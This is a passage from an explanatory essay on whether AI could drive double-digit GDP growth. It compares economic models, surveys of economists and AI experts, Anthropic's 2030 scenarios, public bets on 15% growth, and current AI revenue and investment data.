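GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. At that value, the formula for the largest possible increase implies that automating 30% of tasks can raise output at most 2.5-fold, so growth could average 20% a year for about five years before output reached the limit. For growth to continue beyond that, AI would have to take over more tasks in the meantime.

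Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates, and they call its default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The model assumes a planner who knows the future and invests whatever is best for consumers over the long run. Since workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, the planner would spend enormous sums to automate their work sooner.

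In a more cautious version of the model, AI developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors were unsure how much work AI would ever do, and people who lost their jobs never moved to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. But even with the first two of these assumptions, the planner invested about 15% of world output in AI at the start, far more than anyone was actually investing.

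The remaining gap suggests that GATE omits something important. According to Potlogea and Ho, critics say it ignores the time firms need to adopt AI, the difficulty of building robots, and the power of large companies to restrict supply. Other critics call it too conservative, because it omits productivity growth outside AI and doesn't allow software to improve itself explosively. The first set of omissions would make GATE's growth estimates too high and the second would make them too low, but the errors don't necessarily cancel out.

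Wachter and Wachter infer AI's effect on growth from investment and share prices instead of modelling tasks. In their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and long-term growth averages about 7% a year, with substantial risk. Investors' expectations could be wrong, but this method at least starts from money people have committed.

### From time horizons to GDP

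None of these models uses METR's time horizon, but a rough calculation can connect it to GDP. Suppose that in some occupation, tasks that take a person over two hours are half as common as tasks that take over one hour, and the share keeps halving each time the length doubles. If the time horizon doubles every six months, the share of tasks AI can't do halves every six months, falling from 50% to 3% in two years.

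That would be a complete break with the past 80 years, when the share of automated tasks rose slowly and roughly linearly. The calculation also assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as it succeeds half the time in tests.

Automating one occupation does little for GDP by itself. If an industry accounts for a share x of the economy and nothing can replace the rest, automating it completely multiplies GDP by at most 1/(1 − x). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by about 2%. Office work and other cognitive labour might be 30%, for a rise of 43%. Spread over ten years, that adds 3.6 percentage points to yearly growth. To add more than 10 points, AI would have to automate all of this work in about three years, unless it also made the rest of the economy more productive.

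We can also estimate growth by treating AI systems as extra workers. The United States has about 160 million workers. If labour earns 60% of income and the stock of machines stays the same, adding 10 million AI workers would raise output by about 4%, and adding 50 million would raise it by 18%. If developers add 100,000 AI workers in the first year and quadruple the number they add each year after that, output grows by 2% in the fourth year, 9% in the fifth, 29% in the sixth and 68% in the seventh. As in Christiano's model, growth is in the 10–30% range for only about a year.

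The fourfold increase matches a time horizon that doubles every six months, but no evidence links the two. A longer horizon lets an AI do more kinds of jobs, while the number of AI workers depends mostly on the number of chips and how efficiently software uses them.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas expect AI capabilities to explode, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet money on growth staying low, in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

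Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and most people would call that a huge change. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and 100 times as large in 30. This is a useful check on intuition, but it doesn't show that such growth can't happen. Moll and Imas stress that nothing in standard theory rules it out, but argue that five assumptions all have to hold for it to happen. Erdil and Besiroglu's review, published three years earlier, answers several of the same doubts.

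**Fast automation across the whole economy.** Erdil and Besiroglu think the gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation could last 30 or 40 years at most. Even slow automation can produce fast growth near the end, because the last tasks are the worst bottlenecks. Suppose σ is 0.5 and firms automate one percentage point of all tasks every year. By the formula for the largest possible increase, output grows by 2% in the first year, 4% when half the tasks remain, 11% when a fifth remain and 23% when a tenth remain. Growth takes almost 80 years to reach 10%, then stays in the 10–30% range for about 13 years.

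This example supports Erdil and Besiroglu on whether such growth could happen, and Moll and Imas on when it would. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a similar result using the history of American automation. Coey writes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that their draft implies output will be only 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. He objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that an economist could have built it ten years ago. Past rates of automation are a poor guide if AI automates work much faster than earlier machines did.

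Regulation could also slow adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would give up too much by holding back. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until Britain repealed the bans in the 1840s. This shows that it is hard to stop a technology from spreading between countries. It is weaker evidence about domestic rules that require a human doctor or judge, which are easier to enforce.

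**Spending on what AI automates would have to stay high.** The bottlenecks Moll and Imas have in mind are messy jobs, services that people want from other people, and scarce physical inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people will insist on human work for 5–10% of today's tasks, which would still allow output to rise more than a thousandfold with a σ of 0.7. But the Foundation for American Innovation points out that people can come to want human work even where machines could do it. Machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington, DC, earn far more than the average worker in India because their customers can afford to have a person serve them. If people keep creating jobs like this as they get richer, the share of work they want done by humans won't stay at 5–10%.

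Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5% of the Earth's habitable area, and that far more sunlight reaches the Earth than people use. If land and sunlight allow output to grow 100-fold, growth of 30% a year could continue for 17 years. However, people may not be able to build mines and power stations fast enough. The best precedent for such rapid growth is China's catch-up growth, which they say reached around 15% in single years.

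Growth this fast would need buyers for the output and firms willing to invest. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages collapse if AI takes over all work. The owners of capital could still buy what AI makes, and governments could tax them and give money to everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that one person's spending must be another's income, but accepts that governments and central banks can usually correct a shortage of demand.

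Erdil and Besiroglu take more seriously the possibility that people won't want ten times as much of the same goods. They answer that giving everyone the living standards of the richest people in their own country would multiply GDP many times over without new technology, so demand wouldn't limit growth for a while. Investment looks harder to secure, since Korinek and Suh need more than half of all output to be invested, and the share in GATE starts at about a quarter.

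**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** If cyberattacks destroyed an extra 10% of all capital every year, growth in Korinek and Suh's formula would fall from 18% to 13%. A single attack of that size would wipe out about one year's growth at most, unless it made people afraid to use AI at all. None of the nine objections in Erdil and Besiroglu's review is about cyberattacks. They do consider a different problem, that AI might be too unreliable for firms to use without supervision, and conclude that this could prevent explosive growth if it left people doing 25% of tasks and σ were about 0.33.

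Growth of 10–30% a year doesn't seem to require explosive technological growth from automated research. Korinek and Suh get 18% from automation and investment alone, and in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap AI workers produce more than 30% without any new ideas. Faster research would still help in the near term, because someone has to invent the robots and cheaper chips that full automation requires.

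Charles Jones, who is sceptical that a growth explosion is near, agrees that replacing all labour with capital in both production and research would give increasing returns. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes him on this, but warns that economists build their models to explain a particular setting. The further they take a model from that setting, the less sure they can be that its simplifications are harmless. No economy has run without workers, so this warning applies to every estimate above 10%.

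An outcome is less likely when it depends on several assumptions, but how much less depends on how closely the assumptions are connected. If five assumptions are independent and each has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 17%. If they always held or failed together, it would be 70%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are closely connected, because an AI good enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. If AGI arrives, they put the chance of growth above 30% a year this century at about 50%. Moll and Imas are considering only the next 10–15 years, so both pairs could be right.

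## Do forecasters expect such growth, and is any of it visible yet?

Most economists expect American growth to stay far below 10% a year. Their typical forecast is 2.5%, rising to about 3.5% if AI progresses very quickly. Double-digit figures come from models in which AI takes over a large share of human work, and from a few people who work or used to work at AI companies. So far, AI has added to growth mainly through the construction of data centres.

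### What economists and AI experts predict

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The participants, who spent eight hours on the survey on average, first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030:

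- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

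Participants then forecast real GDP growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives each group's median forecast of average yearly growth.

| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If rapid, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
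| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The US economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, so the overall forecasts look like a continuation of recent growth. But the economists surveyed are more optimistic than most government and private forecasters, who typically expect growth to slow to 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist gives only a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7% a year in the late 2040s. The equivalent figure for the median AI expert is 9.3%. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10%.

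The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. An ageing population and trade wars could offset some of AI's benefits. Several economists also doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

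Some suggested that GDP would be lower if many people stopped working. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. If labour earns 60% of income, this decline would reduce growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year, so it explains little of the gap between 3.5% and 10% growth.

The survey closed in February 2026, when METR's time horizon reached about 12 hours, already longer than the one-day software jobs in the slow scenario for 2030. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, and the scenarios also cover robots and creative work, but a 39% chance of the slow scenario now looks high, at least for software.

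### From 0.07 percentage points to 30%

The economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 forecasts of AI's effect on growth in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points a year. The median is about 0.7 points, taking the midpoint where a forecast gives a range. The other two forecasts are Korinek and Suh's 18% and the 30% from Epoch AI's GATE model.

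Some of the listed forecasts are for GDP, some for output per worker and some for total factor productivity. The two highest are total growth rates, not additions to normal growth. GATE's figure isn't a prediction by its lead author, Ege Erdil, who has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

The lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points a year. He starts from research suggesting that AI could affect 20% of tasks, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years:

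20% × 23% = 4.6% of all tasks

He assumes that AI cuts the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%, which lowers the full cost, including machines and other capital, by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

Raising Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks AI will affect, which critics often call too low, isn't enough to produce explosive growth. Even if AI helped with every task in the economy, a cost saving of 15% would raise productivity by only about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. Double-digit growth requires AI that is much cheaper than people, or so plentiful that the economy can do far more work than before.

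### Anthropic's scenarios and the $44 trillion economy

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, fills part of the gap between the low and high forecasts. It describes three possible paths for the American economy to 2030 but doesn't say how likely each one is.

The productivity gain in their model depends on the product of three numbers: the share of human tasks that AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much it helps each time. The model measures the last as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.80 means AI makes a task about 2.2 times as productive.

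| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in logs | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three | 0.4–0.6% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 24% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

By these figures, AI now plays a part in about 1.4% of the work people do (14% × 10%). In the extreme scenario, that share rises to 30% by 2030, which requires it to more than double every year. Growth reaches 15% a year by the end of the scenario, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed.

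This is where Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, got a figure that drew attention at the 2026 meetings of the IMF and World Bank. He said an internal model suggested that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, though he acknowledged that this sounded far-fetched. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* traces the figure to the extreme scenario's $44.4 trillion and reports that the model uses 2025 prices, so it is adjusted for inflation.

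In the model, GDP without AI grows by 2% a year to about $33.5 trillion at the start of 2030, which implies about $31.3 trillion in mid-2026. Growing from there to the extreme scenario's $44.4 trillion in three and a half years takes average growth of about 10% a year. The same calculation gives about 4% for the substantial scenario and 2.5% for the modest one. If the $44.4 trillion had included inflation of 2% a year since 2025, real growth in the extreme scenario would average less than 8%.

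Growth could be faster than the model predicts, because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics and because physical tasks keep its research sector from producing an intelligence explosion. But the model also leaves out financial crises and catastrophes, which could slow growth, and it assumes that the economy can add capital faster than past saving rates suggest.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has talked of 10–15% annual growth, which is close to the extreme scenario. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growth could reach 30% a year or more.

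The next table compares the main forecasts by total GDP growth, adding normal growth of 2% a year to those that give only AI's contribution.

| Forecast | Real growth per year | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | Ten years from 2024 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Surveyed economists | 2.5% | 2025–29 and 2045–49 | None |
| Surveyed economists | 3.5% | 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
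| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | Ten years | Businesses have widely adopted AI |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | None |
| Surveyed AI experts | 5.3% | 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Anthropic, extreme | 10%, reaching 15% | Mid-2026 to 2030 | AI does almost half of cognitive work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | Long run | Machines can do all work |
| GATE | 30%, worldwide | By 2035 | Investment is close to ideal |

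Many of these forecasts are compatible because the forecasters were answering different questions. Korinek and Suh could be right about an economy without human workers even if Acemoglu is right about the next ten years.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by comparing the variation in growth forecasts between the three AI scenarios with the variation within each one. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), differences between scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance.

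Suppose, for example, that forecasts average 2.2% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighted by the economists' probabilities for each scenario, these averages have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of about 0.4 points. If the standard deviation within each scenario is 1.8 points, differences between scenarios account for 0.4² / (0.4² + 1.8²), or about 5% of the total variance. Knowing which scenario came true would then narrow the range of likely growth rates only slightly.

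The result is evidence against Cunningham's view, but weaker evidence than it appears from the 5.2% alone. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so people can still imagine very different AI in 2050. "Rapid" is also a broad category. One person might picture a few expensive systems that outperform experts, and another might picture billions of cheap robots, but the calculation treats the difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Some of the variance within a scenario also reflects each person's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between people.

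In Anthropic's model, assumptions about AI's capabilities and its adoption both matter. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks as in the modest one, people use it three times as often for those tasks, and the gain per use is 2.7 times as large. These differences multiply to a factor of 20. The first and third mainly concern what AI can do, and the second concerns how quickly people adopt it.

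Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, in which growth averages about 4% a year. Yet the public in Karger's survey, asked directly about growth, predicted 2.4% for 2025–29. The surveys had different respondents, but the gap suggests that many people expect more from AI than their growth forecasts reflect. They either haven't worked out the economic consequences or expect obstacles that aren't in the model.

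The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu argued over such obstacles in a 2023 debate about explosive growth. Clancy gave more weight to the work that would still need people and to the slow pace of physical experiments, while Besiroglu thought sufficiently capable AI would probably overcome these obstacles.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, several people bet money on whether such growth will occur. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* uses the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for real GDP per head. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per head is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by the same quarter a year earlier.

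Measuring from the previous peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The terms also specify that per-capita figures count only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

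At four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%. Presumably that side thought its chance was higher than 20%, and the other side thought it was lower. Fast growth would also make people much richer, and money is worth less to richer people, so the fast-growth side might want better odds than its beliefs alone would require. MacAskill, a philosopher, would have his winnings go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

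The bet's terms don't require AI to cause the growth. US GDP grew by about 19% in 1942, so growth from another mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War could also meet them.

If the economy grew by 15% in one year and 2.5% in each of the other four, its five-year average, the kind of measure Karger and colleagues asked about, would be only 4.9%. But even in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave only a 10% chance that growth would average more than 5.5% in 2025–29. Most of the economists surveyed would probably side with Moll, as *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) does.

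The bet may have grown since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reported a stake of $80,000 for Moll against $20,000. It also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and that the economist Robin Hanson supported Moll's. According to the same article, the economist Gad Levanon expects more moderate growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

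Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, with a higher threshold and a longer deadline. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The energy condition would help if GDP failed to reflect the change. That is a real possibility, since Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers GDP a weak guide to which technological future would leave people better off.

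### Building AI and using it

Building data centres adds to GDP even if nobody uses them, whereas using AI adds to GDP only if it helps people produce more or better goods and services. A takeoff depends on the use of AI, but construction is much easier to see in current data.

EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That is more than half of the economy's average growth rate from 2021 to 2025. The contribution comes from the increase in spending, which would be about $430 billion in a $31 trillion economy. If companies kept spending at the new level, the contribution would fall to zero the next year.

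For construction alone to add 10 points to growth, spending would have to rise by about $3.1 trillion in one year and by even more the year after. Imports reduce the effect because GDP counts only domestic production. An extra $430 billion of spending would add only 0.7 points if half of it went on imported chips and equipment.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, found much weaker signs of growth from using AI. Most of its analysis dates from June 2026. It finds that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effect on national productivity appears to be small. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but the rise mostly began before generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) became widespread.

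Demand for data centres has also pushed up the prices of memory chips and other components, enough to raise overall inflation. Some of the extra spending therefore goes towards higher prices for the same equipment, which doesn't count as real growth. AI's effects on employment are small and mixed so far, although there is some evidence that it has affected people early in their careers.

The small productivity effect is about what Anthropic's model would predict. Census data cited by Korinek and colleagues show that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, but many used AI for only a few tasks. If GDP rises in the same proportion to the product as in the modest scenario, AI has so far raised GDP by only about 0.5–0.8% in total. Normal year-to-year changes in growth could easily hide an effect that small.

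We therefore can't tell from current data which scenario the economy is in, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Carollo and colleagues expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity, and think productivity growth may rise further over the next several years as firms learn to use it.

### How large is AI's share of the economy?

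Revenue gives a rough idea of how much work AI is doing. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. The two total about $135 billion a year, or 0.4% of US GDP.

Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited. The figures are also run rates, which scale a short period's revenue up to a full year, so the companies may not have earned that much in any actual year.

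Revenue also overstates how much an AI company adds to GDP, which is its value added: its revenue minus what it buys from other firms. If it earns $100 and pays $60 to rent computers, its value added is only $40. Some of the $60 may be value added at the cloud company, but some goes on imported chips, which don't count toward GDP. But the total leaves out AI revenue at companies such as Google, and any benefit to users beyond what they pay.

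We can use the additive model, where total output is human output plus AI output, to calculate how long it would take to go from a share of 0.4% to the growth rates of a slow takeoff. We assume that human output stays constant.

| Yearly growth in AI output | Time until total growth reaches 10% | Time until total growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 100% (doubling) | 4.8 years | 6.7 years |
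| 50% | 10 years | 15 years |

If AI's value added is only half its revenue, the starting share is 0.2%. That delays each date by one doubling of AI output, which takes about seven and a half months in the first row and a year in the second. The dates therefore depend much more on the speed of growth than on the exact starting share.

OpenAI's revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that isn't enough reason to forecast the growth in the first row, because the additive model assumes that AI can replace people at everything. AI can also take revenue from other products without raising total output, and if people remain a bottleneck, AI's share of spending can shrink as it gets cheaper. To follow the first row, AI output would have to reach about $1.6 trillion a year by early 2029, twelve times the two companies' combined revenue today.
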